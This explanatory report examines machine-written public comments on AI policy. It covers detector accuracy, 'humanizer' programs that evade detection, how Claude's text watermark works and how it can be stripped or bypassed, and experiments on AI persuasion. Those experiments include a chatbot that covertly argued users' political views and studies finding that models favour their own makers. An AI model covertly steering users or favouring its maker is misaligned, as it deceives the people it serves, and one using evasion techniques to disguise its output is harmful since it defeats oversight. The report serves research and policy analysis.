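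Outside researchers have tested these tools on writing that predates ChatGPT and is therefore almost certainly human. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used passages ranging from novels to restaurant reviews. Epoch AI, a research group, used writing by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and Isley and colleagues used old admissions essays. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used abstracts of academic papers, and Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used web pages.

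| Test | Human text | Wrongly flagged | Machine-written text missed | Help from a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0.7%, Originality.ai 0.1% | Pangram 1–3%, GPTZero 0.3–3%, Originality.ai 3–37% | None declared |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages of about 500 words | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0%, Originality.ai 4% | 1% or less for all three, with a plain prompt | None mentioned |
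| Isley and colleagues | Essays from 2020–22 | Pangram 0.3% of applicants, GPTZero 0.8% | Not measured | Free access from GPTZero |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0% | Pangram 3%, GPTZero about 15%, for newly written abstracts | Access from Pangram |
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 web pages from 2019–21 | Pangram 0.01% | Pangram 29%, for texts in languages other than English | Free credits from Pangram |

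The figures from Jabarian and Imas use a threshold of 0.5 for every detector. Their headline results are even better, but they tuned those thresholds on the same passages they used to test the detectors. An agency couldn't do that without already knowing which comments humans wrote.

A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a false-positive rate as high as 0.6 percent. The web-page test was large enough to give a more precise estimate. Pangram flagged two of 20,100 pages, almost exactly the one in 10,000 that it advertises. The free credits are a reason for some caution, but the test was hard to rig because the researchers chose the pages.

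AI-generated text can be detected much more reliably than the reputation of AI detectors suggests, at least by Pangram on ordinary English prose. GPTZero is nearly as good, but the two sometimes give different results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), whose authors include Pangram staff, compared them on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had classed as AI-generated and half as human-written. GPTZero gave a different result for 118 articles, including 108 that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and GPTZero classed as human-written.

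### Short comments

Many letters to legislators are only a few sentences long, which gives a detector little text to analyze. On passages of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5 percent of human texts, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3 percent. Pangram usually missed few machine-written passages. It missed 22 percent of the short news passages by one Claude model, but that was probably only two passages out of nine.

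Most detector vendors recommend a minimum text length. An agency that runs every two-line email through a detector anyway should expect a false-positive rate of about 1 or 2 percent, rather than 0.01 percent.

### Edited and disguised text

Detectors are least useful when a person and a model both worked on the text. Karr and colleagues gave Google's Gemini real abstracts and asked it to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the improved abstracts from 2013–15 and 80 percent of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent, respectively. The researchers call these light edits, although their prompt also asked for text that sounded more human and didn't limit Gemini to correcting grammar. Still, many real commenters paste a draft into a chatbot and ask it to make the writing better.

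Some detectors have a "mixed" label for such cases, but it is much less reliable. When Isley and colleagues counted mixed labels as AI use, the share of pre-ChatGPT applicants whom Pangram wrongly flagged rose from under 1 percent to between 6 and 12 percent, depending on the year. A consultation that allowed AI-assisted comments but banned AI-generated ones would therefore be very hard to police. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about academic peer review.

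People can also disguise machine-written text. Epoch AI showed three models samples of an author's work and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10 percent of the imitations, GPTZero 11 percent and Originality.ai 18 percent. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to detect, and each detector missed about a quarter of them. Detectors may also miss many machine-written technical comments on AI rules, which are the comments an agency is most obliged to answer.

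"Humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to evade detection, have had mixed results. Jabarian and Imas found in 2025 that Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text rewritten by one humanizer, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. A year later, Karr and colleagues tried a different humanizer, and both detectors missed more than 96 percent of the rewritten abstracts. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether those abstracts still made sense, though a campaign posing as ordinary citizens may not mind some clumsy prose.

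Formatting causes errors too. Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and stray formatting code from their essays before testing them. This changed the result for 1,015 essays, 865 of which were no longer labeled "AI". Public comments often include letterheads and passages quoted from the agency's own proposal, so staff should remove these before testing comments.

### Writers working in a second language

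The best-known complaint about detectors is that they mistake non-native English speakers' writing for machine-written text, which was certainly true of early ones. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test in which seven popular detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from an English exam for non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The exam essays that all seven got wrong had especially low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their wording.

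Newer evidence on bias against non-native writers is more reassuring. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech in three types of detector.

The problem remains, however, because agencies may use worse software. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT. The detectors flagged anywhere from none of the manuscripts to all of them. The study didn't test Pangram or GPTZero, and one of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, but the company's interest hardly explains such a wide range. A detection result therefore means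 very little without the name and version of the detector.

### Why a good detector can still be wrong half the time

Suppose a docket contains 10,000 comments, and a detector catches 90 percent of machine-written text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text. The chance that a flagged comment is machine-written depends on how many of the 10,000 a machine wrote.

| | If 10 percent are machine-written | If 1 percent are machine-written |
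|---|---|---|
| Machine-written comments | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Human-written comments | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9 percent | 52 percent |

The detector is equally accurate in both dockets, but the second has so many human comments that the 1 percent it wrongly flags outnumber the machine-written comments it catches. An official who wrote to everyone with a flagged comment in that docket would mostly be accusing innocent people.

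People easily confuse the false-positive rate with the chance that a flagged text is human. The romance blogger makes this mistake, describing Pangram's advertised rate as a one in 10,000 chance that a person wrote a flagged text. Even if the advertised rate is right, the second docket would have about one wrong flag alongside the 90 correct ones, so the chance would be about one in 91. That is still low enough that the mistake does little harm there, but it could be serious with a cheaper detector or very short comments.

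### Estimating the share for a whole docket

Detectors are more useful for estimating how much of a docket is machine-written. The flagged comments consist of the machine-written ones that the detector caught and the human ones that it got wrong. If p is the true machine-written share and q is the flagged share, then:

q = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Rearranging this gives the true share:

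p = (q − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the first docket, the detector flagged 990 of 10,000 comments, so q is 9.9 percent. Subtracting the 1 percent false-positive rate leaves 8.9 percent. Dividing that by 89 percent, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, gives 0.1, or 10 percent, which is the correct answer. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction.

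The formula works by subtracting the number of false flags the agency should expect. It doesn't identify which flags are false, so the agency can't use it to clear any of the 90 people the detector wrongly flagged. An agency could accurately report that about a tenth of its docket was machine-written without knowing whether a particular comment was.

The result is only as accurate as the two error rates, and a detector's advertised rates may not apply to public comments. The table shows how the result changes if the agency assumes different rates for the same two dockets.

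| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Estimate when 9.9 percent are flagged | Estimate when 1.89 percent are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| 90 percent | 2 percent | 9 percent | Below zero |
| 60 percent | 1 percent | 15 percent | 1.5 percent |

Assuming a false-positive rate of 2 percent instead of 1 hardly changes the estimated share of machine-written text when that share is large, but it can reduce the estimate to zero when the share is small.

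Visokay and colleagues found that a detector can wrongly flag human text much more often than assumed. They set a free version of Pangram's detector to wrongly flag 1 percent of human text in a standard collection. On real web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of pages in English and 28.5 percent of pages in English and another language. The researchers used these old pages to correct their later estimates. An agency could do the same with comments it received before ChatGPT's release, as long as it excluded the Idaho comments.

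The detection rate is harder to estimate, because nobody knows which models a covert campaign used or how it disguised the text. If the campaign's comments evaded the detector more often than the test texts did, the formula will underestimate how many comments were machine-written. Random error is also larger in small dockets. In an AI docket of 350 comments, all written by people, a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate would usually flag between one and seven, so the agency can conclude almost nothing from a handful of flags in a docket that size.

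### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output to make the text recognisable later. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the version now in Claude, which is based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of likely candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", it could choose "overcast" or "grey". The model normally makes this choice at random, but with a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the text contains the words that the key would produce.

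As a simplified example, suppose a comment has 20 places where either of two words would work equally well. If Claude wrote the comment, all 20 choices will match the key. In text from anywhere else, about ten would match by chance, and all 20 would match only about once in a million times. With only five such places, all five would match by chance once in 32 times, so a watermark is of little use in a very short comment.

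A watermark, which is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices, can survive some editing. If 100 word choices fit the pattern and editing randomized half of them, about 75 would still fit, because half of the altered choices would match by chance. Text without a watermark would average about 50 matches and almost never reach 75. A complete rewrite removes the pattern. Factual passages carry less of it because there may be only one right word.

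Unlike a detector, a watermark doesn't depend on whether someone writes like a machine, so in principle a person with a plain or formal style should be no more likely to trigger it than anyone else. However, Anthropic didn't publish error rates with its explanation, so outsiders can't yet say how well the watermark works in practice.

### The EU rule and Anthropic's announcement

Anthropic introduced the watermark because of the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required companies that provide generative AI in the EU to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Anthropic and about 190 others signed a voluntary code of practice on how to do this.

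Anthropic disclosed its plan to watermark Claude's text and images in a help article on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026), and published a longer explanation four days later. The watermark applies worldwide, and users can't turn it off, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes. Anthropic said it had no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also listed most older Claude models as carrying the watermark, some less reliably.

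Only people with access to the key can check for the watermark. Anthropic is offering a detection service to selected organisations, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers. The offer follows from a European code, so it's unclear whether an American state agency would qualify.

A positive result shows only that Claude was probably involved. It can't distinguish a comment that Claude invented from one that Claude heavily edited. It also doesn't identify the user, so it can't link 500 suspicious comments to one account. Translations carry the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. If a shop owner wrote her objection in Vietnamese and had Claude translate it into English, it would look the same to the test as an objection that Claude wrote from scratch for a lobbyist.

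Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, fears that people will use the mark to attack anyone who used AI at all. He notes that the EU code doesn't require marking for text that a model only translated or cleaned up. He doubts Anthropic's reason for marking everything worldwide, but concedes that separating these uses would be complicated. His worry seems justified for public comments, where opponents would welcome a reason to dismiss a letter they disagree with.

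The larger problem is that a company can watermark only the models it runs. No one can use Anthropic's key to identify text from another developer's model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are even harder to watermark, because whoever runs the model also controls the software that picks the words and can leave the watermark out. A propagandist doesn't need the best model to write a complaint about regulation, since Weiss generated his comments with GPT-2. So watermarks will mostly identify people who had no reason to hide their use of AI, along with careless astroturfers, and a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the comment.

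### Timing, accounts and metadata

Signs of coordination have exposed more fake comments than AI-text detectors have. An agency's server can record when each comment arrived, which internet connection it came from and how the sender moved through the form. Staff can compare these records with normal traffic to find sudden bursts, then check whether the comments in a burst share a connection, an email provider or a set of new accounts. They can then contact some of the named senders.

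This works whether a person or a machine wrote the text. It exposed the British vaping responses, which contained no text for a detector to analyze. On social media, investigators look for accounts that post the same message at about the same time or share an unlikely combination of interests, as the pro-Nvidia accounts did.

Such records can be good evidence that one program or organisation sent many comments, but they can't show that people's names were used without their consent, because an honest campaign can leave the same traces.

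Patient operators can avoid a burst by spreading their submissions over time and across many internet connections. Small dockets make this easier. An AI docket with 350 comments over 60 days receives about six a day. Forty fake comments would be conspicuous if they all arrived in one afternoon, but not if they arrived one every day and a half. Campaigns that get real people to submit the comments leave even less evidence, because the connections and accounts are real too.

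Outsiders usually can't check this evidence, because most agencies publish only the comments.

### What a flag leaves open

Even if an agency knew exactly which comments a machine had written, it wouldn't know which ones were astroturfing. Its list would include the shop owner's translated objection, though she is real and believes what she wrote, and would leave out a letter that a human copywriter wrote for a secretly funded alliance.

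A detector can't establish whether the person named below a comment exists, agreed to the message or received payment for it.

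## How much of the public record on AI policy is machine-written?

Nobody knows how much of the public record on AI policy is machine-written. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes research that looked for machine-written text in peer reviews, clinical trial registrations, earnings calls and court opinions, but nobody appears to have published a study that ran an AI-text detector over an AI-policy docket. The closest measurements, from dockets on telecommunications and student aid, range from about 1 percent to 30 percent.

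### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what should go into the Trump administration's AI strategy, the AI Action Plan. Paul McCartney, Sam Altman and the governor of New York were among those who wrote or signed comments, according to Tech Brew (2025). NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, has posted 10,068 responses on the official page, *Comments Received in Response to*.

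*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, attributes 9,313 of the responses to individuals and 721 to organisations. About 95 percent of the individual comments concerned copyright, and many of those dealt with the effect on artists. More than 90 percent were negative, extremely short and without substance. About 40 percent, or 3,700, were anonymous or carried an obvious pseudonym.

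In a White House press release, Michael Kratsios, the science office's director, said the "huge volume" of comments reflected Americans' deep interest in AI and showed how important the plan was. That description was generous, since several thousand of the comments were complaints about copyright. His statement also shows that officials like to cite the number of comments, even though the law doesn't require them to consider it.

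NITRD removed duplicates, irrelevant submissions and sensitive personal information before publishing the responses. It doesn't report how many duplicates there were, so outsiders can't tell how large any form-letter campaign was.

### Other consultations on AI

Other large AI consultations have been about copyright. The US Copyright Office's 2023 inquiry drew more than 10,000 comments, and a British consultation on copyright and AI, which closed in February 2025, drew more than 11,500. The British government wanted to let developers train AI on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. According to its December 2025 progress report, 3 percent of those who answered the online questionnaire supported that option, while 88 percent wanted to require developers to get a licence in every case. Writers, artists and musicians have an obvious reason to object, and they have unions to organise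 them, so a lopsided result isn't a sign that responses were faked.

Consultations on AI rules in general tend to be much smaller. Before proposing the AI Act, the European Commission consulted on a 2020 white paper and received 1,215 contributions, including 406 from individuals and 352 from companies and business associations. The proposal drew about 300 comments in 2021. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of AI consultations in three countries, counts 161 individuals among the Australian respondents, 47 of them anonymous. Individuals made up 36 percent of the respondents and firms 24 percent.

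A draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote to advise the state on the most advanced models, drew just over 60 submissions. The group summarised them without naming individual respondents, in line with the privacy terms of its feedback form. Outsiders can therefore check only the respondents who published their own submissions.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) had drawn 40 comments by 20 July, 11 days before the deadline. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other groups, and the Consumer Federation of America (2026) dated their comments on the closing day and asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed with the FTC that some state AI laws threaten free speech but urged it to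 be restrained about its own powers. These are real organisations that sign their letters and have well-known views, so it hardly matters whether a model helped draft the letters.

### Inflating the count without writing anything

The reported size of a docket can also mislead. Regulations.gov, the federal website for comments, used to ask people who attached a file whether it represented more than one person and, if so, how many. It then added that number, up to 999,999, to the docket's total of comments received. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a public lands docket, where the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

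Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000. Until the government removed a question from the comment form on 4 September 2026, one person could fake mass opposition to a rule with a single comment and no language model.

Even the corrected figure for the grants proposal is exceptionally high. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that federal rulemakings rarely attract 100,000 comments. The number of published comments is a safer measure than the number received, although agencies may omit duplicates from what they publish, as NITRD did.

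### *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*

Tran and colleagues published the broadest study of federal AI dockets in November 2026. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model". The search returned 208 results, from which they kept 40 dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. They used freedom of information requests to obtain 146 comments that weren't public, which brought the total to 13,698 comments.

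That total probably includes the Action Plan responses, because the researchers downloaded comments from NITRD. If all 10,068 are in it, the other 39 dockets averaged only about 93 comments each, and the overall average of nearly 350 is too high to represent a typical AI docket. The total would then be too small to also include the comments on the Copyright Office's inquiry.

The researchers then removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, because earlier work suggested that such comments rarely contain much of substance. Individuals had written about 80 percent of the comments removed in this step. They also removed duplicates, near-duplicates, supplementary attachments and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments.

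Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining comments, more than any other group. For comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, while individuals included about 40 percent fewer. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations relied more on laws and government documents than the firms they often represent, which suggests some companies leave the formal argument to their associations.

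Many commenters also cited themselves. Thirty-eight organisations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities, accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations. About 42 percent of citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review when the comment was submitted.

The study is good evidence about who supplies regulators with sources, but it can't show whether some of the commenters were invented. The researchers discarded short and duplicated comments, where a campaign posing as ordinary citizens would most likely appear, and didn't run an AI detector on the rest. They matched citations against databases of published research, a method that could be adapted to look for one sign of careless machine writing. Language models sometimes invent references, so a group of comments with untraceable sources would be worth investigating.

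They do reproduce one pair of near-duplicates. Both writers call themselves "an everyday American", one an artist in animation and the other the owner of a small business serving the entertainment industry. Both then complain, in almost the same words, that OpenAI and Google want special exceptions to copyright law. The pair could have come from two real people filling in a shared template, or from a program that swapped the occupations, much as one swapped synonyms in the net neutrality docket. The template seems more likely, since plenty of real artists hold this view, but the only way to be sure is to ask the writers.

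### Why one study found 1 percent and another 30

The Technology Policy Institute ran the AI detector Pangram on every comment in two FCC proceedings, one on replacing traditional telephone networks and one on satellite licensing, and found almost no comments written entirely by AI. In *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes*, Lambert (2026) tested comments to the US Department of Education about student aid changes and found far more. She is the marketing director of Originality.ai, which sells the detector she used, and her article ends by recommending it.

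| | FCC proceedings | Student aid docket |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Pangram | Originality.ai |
| Comments tested | All 144 | 707 of 1,124 |
| Typical comment | A long filing from a company, trade group or advocacy organisation | About 200 words |
| Classed as human | 131 (91 percent) | 491 (69 percent) |
| Classed as AI | 2 "fully AI generated" (1 percent); 11 others showed some sign of AI | 215 "likely AI" (30 percent) |

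Much of the gap probably reflects a real difference in who commented. A telecommunications lawyer who files at the FCC every month has templates and old filings to work from. A student or a small college writing to the government for the first time has more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

The two studies also counted differently. Pangram divided the FCC filings into 1,891 overlapping passages, about 13 per comment, and labelled 3 percent of the passages as AI-generated. A long filing with several machine-written sections, such as the satellite company's, did not count as fully AI-generated. Counting every filing with some sign of AI would raise the FCC share from 1 percent to 9 percent. Short comments are more likely to be all human or all machine, and Originality.ai gave each one a single label. Lambert doesn't say what score a comment needed to count as "likely AI".

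False positives alone are unlikely to explain the 30 percent. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai flagged 4 percent of human texts and caught nearly all the machine-written texts produced with plain prompts. Correcting for those error rates would lower the estimate only to about 28 percent. But the detector may do worse on letters about student loans than on the texts in that test. Some of the flagged commenters may have written their own draft and asked a chatbot to polish it.

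The 417 comments under 100 words, which Lambert left out, make a bigger difference. The machine-written share of the whole docket would be 19 percent if people wrote all of them and 56 percent if models did. The true share is probably closer to 19 percent, because few people need a chatbot to write such a short comment.

Lambert's evidence doesn't support her further conclusion that the topics most important to policy attracted the most AI-written comments. She bases it on the 84 percent of flagged comments that contained words about eligibility, but she gives no equivalent figure for the human comments, which may have mentioned eligibility just as often. The flagged comments were also longer, averaging 250 words against 185, so they had more room to mention any topic.

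Running both detectors on both dockets would show how much of the gap comes from the software. Neither study examined whether any of the commenters were fake, and this comparison would not reveal that either.

### What the Action Plan files could reveal

A detector would probably find some machine-written text in an AI docket even if nobody had organised a campaign. In a July 2026 sample, Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) reports a strong recent increase in such content in British and Swedish parliamentary documents, whose authors consistently did not disclose it. AI companies and their consultants presumably use chatbots at least as much as politicians do, while the angry artists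 who dominate the Action Plan file presumably use them less.

Anyone can download the Action Plan responses and test them for machine-written text. The 721 submissions from organisations are the best place to start, because most are probably long enough for a detector to work well. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.3 percent would wrongly flag about two of them. The results would be a useful measure of how much companies, universities and campaign groups rely on language models for their policy work.

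The individual comments would be much harder to interpret. More than 8,000 of them are extremely short, and a false-positive rate of 1 or 2 percent would produce roughly 80 to 170 wrong flags. If the detector flagged 150 comments, models might have written some of them or none.

Even a careful test would not identify the commenters. About 3,700 people gave no name or an obvious pseudonym, so nobody can phone them. The published file also lacks the duplicates that would help reveal a crude campaign. Anthropic's watermark can't help either, because it was introduced more than a year after the comment period closed.

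### Has a covert AI-written campaign reached an AI docket?

Nobody has shown that any AI-policy docket contains a covert campaign written by AI. The Action Plan comments give some evidence against one kind of campaign, in which thousands of invented shopkeepers demand lighter AI rules. Only about 5 percent of the individual comments, or fewer than 500, concerned anything other than copyright, so a campaign of that size would have been conspicuous.

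The file could still contain a small astroturfing campaign. Forty letters from invented citizens, for example, would make up 0.4 percent of it, and a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human comments would produce about 100 false alarms, which would outnumber the fake letters. Letters from invented artists would be harder still to find, even in larger numbers, because they would sound like most of the real comments.

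Agencies have done little to look for such campaigns, at least publicly. The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024) describes two safeguards. Regulations.gov used reCAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and one agency used software that reduced 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. A person can pass reCAPTCHA and then paste in a letter from a chatbot, and the software will count a letter with new wording as distinct. Neither safeguard checks that the named commenter exists.

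In June 2026, some agencies were considering new systems to screen out AI-generated comments, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). In Southern California, three people denied sending emails in their names only after the air district's staff asked them. No agency appears to have published a similar check of a docket on AI policy. The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that these dockets did not receive a huge number of crude machine-written comments, because researchers sorting through them would probably have noticed. It is very weak evidence against a few dozen well-varied letters in a docket of 93 comments.

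## Does AI-written advocacy change minds or decisions?

A few dozen undetected letters matter only if they change what somebody thinks or does. They could persuade the citizens or officials who read them, or make officials less willing to believe letters from real people. Researchers have studied persuading citizens in great detail, but they know much less about persuading officials and almost nothing about the loss of trust.

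### Persuasion in paid experiments

Language models could already write persuasive policy messages when ChatGPT came out. *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, by Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants stated their support for a policy before and after reading a short message. The models' messages changed views more than neutral text did, even on divisive subjects such as an assault weapons ban. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) quotes Robb Willer, one of the researchers, as saying the AI messages were about as persuasive as human ones. The human messages came from ordinary people, though, not professional copywriters.

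Later researchers mostly tested conversations. The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the chat. Those who talked to a model instructed to persuade them moved an average of 9.4 points further than a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the change.

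Astroturfing campaigns mostly produce fixed texts, such as letters and posts, which were less persuasive than conversations with a model. A 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 7 points, while a chat with the same models moved it by about 10. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to make personalised propaganda affordable, but on this evidence it may not be much more persuasive than the ordinary kind.

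The models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with factual claims, and this made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims wrong. But the errors don't seem to persuade people, because a model told to make things up was no more convincing. So a campaign doesn't need to lie, but it will probably spread a lot of false claims unless somebody checks the text.

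Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found that conversations with AI models had large effects on voters' views of a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. The models also got some facts wrong, more often when arguing for right-wing candidates.

AI models can now out-persuade very skilled people in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research issues they had chosen themselves. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no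 better than debaters who had practised against the AI. A two-paragraph letter or a reply on X is too short for a model to benefit from writing more, so a good copywriter could probably match it. The sponsor's main gain from using AI for such texts is that they cost almost nothing.

AI chats can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults whether they wanted to sign a real petition with their name and email address. A conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The instructions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

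That last finding suits campaigns that recruit real people, like the merger website that wrote Antell's letter. The operator only has to find people who vaguely agree and get them to press send, without changing anyone's mind. An official then receives a letter from a real constituent that is much more forceful than the constituent's own opinion. An honest campaign could use the same method, and the petition experiment can't be used to distinguish the two.

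### Experiments about AI itself

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether AI-written advocacy changes minds about an AI law. The closest is *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), in which 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models. Most participants discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. Of the 65 proposals, 34 concerned chatbots, including whether they should be inoffensive by default or draw on a user's past conversations without saying so.

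About 44 percent of those who discussed the chatbot proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 1.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale. That average overstates the models' influence because it counts movement in either direction and people's answers tend to vary slightly between surveys. The models also had no instructions to argue for a side, and most of the proposals were closer to product design than to law. The experiment is decent evidence that people haven't made up their minds about AI, but it doesn't show how much a campaign could change their views.

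*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes AI agents that take part in discussions of AI policy. Their instructions forbid them to manipulate or deceive participants, which is sensible for a consultation but makes the paper unhelpful for estimating what a dishonest campaign could achieve.

### Do chatbots favour their makers?

Researchers also don't seem to have published any measurement of whether chatbots lean for or against AI regulation. Such a lean could matter even without a covert campaign. If thousands of real, sincere people ask a chatbot to help them write comments on an AI bill, a slight tilt in its suggestions would push all their comments the same way.

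Several chatbots favour the companies that made them. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They scored favouritism on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means a model always defends its own maker and always condemns the others. Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The researchers found no such bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. For each of the four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model showed the least.

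One of the prompts asked whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more. Asked this about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, a DeepSeek model said no, adding that "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." The researchers chose that answer because it was unusually favourable. They couldn't tell whether any company had intended the bias, which might simply come from training on employees' writing.

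Other tests give mixed results. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that today's approach to AI would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, after reading a post that tagged an AI company. Claude Opus 4.7 gave an estimate about 3 percent higher when the post tagged Anthropic. Two GPT models showed no change for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a lower estimate for Google. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models often recommend AI as a career or an investment, and that giving a job an AI-related title raised their salary estimates by about 10 percent. But a model that overrates AI won't necessarily oppose regulating it, because it might equally treat AI's power as a reason for more regulation.

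### What happens when nobody has to listen

A weakness of almost all these experiments is that the researchers paid people for their attention. By contrast, most of the China-linked posts that OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much a chatbot's covert arguments change people's views. They built a chatbot and got 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing covertly against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. Eight weeks later, some of the users who had received no covert arguments had one openly persuasive chat on the subject.

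The researchers chose basic income partly because AI developers have promoted it as a response to job losses, so a company might want to steer users towards it. The study is therefore the closest thing to a field test of covert persuasion on AI policy.

The table converts the results to the 100-point scale that Hackenburg and colleagues used in their Science paper.

| What people read | Average change | Experiment |
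|---|---|---|
| A chat with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 | about 10 points | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| A 200-word message by the same models | about 7 points | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| One openly persuasive chat about basic income | about 12 points | Velez and colleagues |
| Eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued about basic income | about 1 point | Velez and colleagues |

The covert arguments rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw the topic mentioned, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Users who did receive an argument moved only about 2 points, probably because a passing remark persuades much less than a whole conversation.

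Coefficient Giving, which also funds AI safety groups, paid for the experiment. But the effect was small, and a funder worried about AI would have hoped for a larger one.

A network of fake accounts must first get strangers to read its posts, whereas the chatbot's users were already reading its answers. If a campaign reaches 1 percent of a state's voters and moves each of them by 7 points, average opinion in the state moves by 0.07 points.

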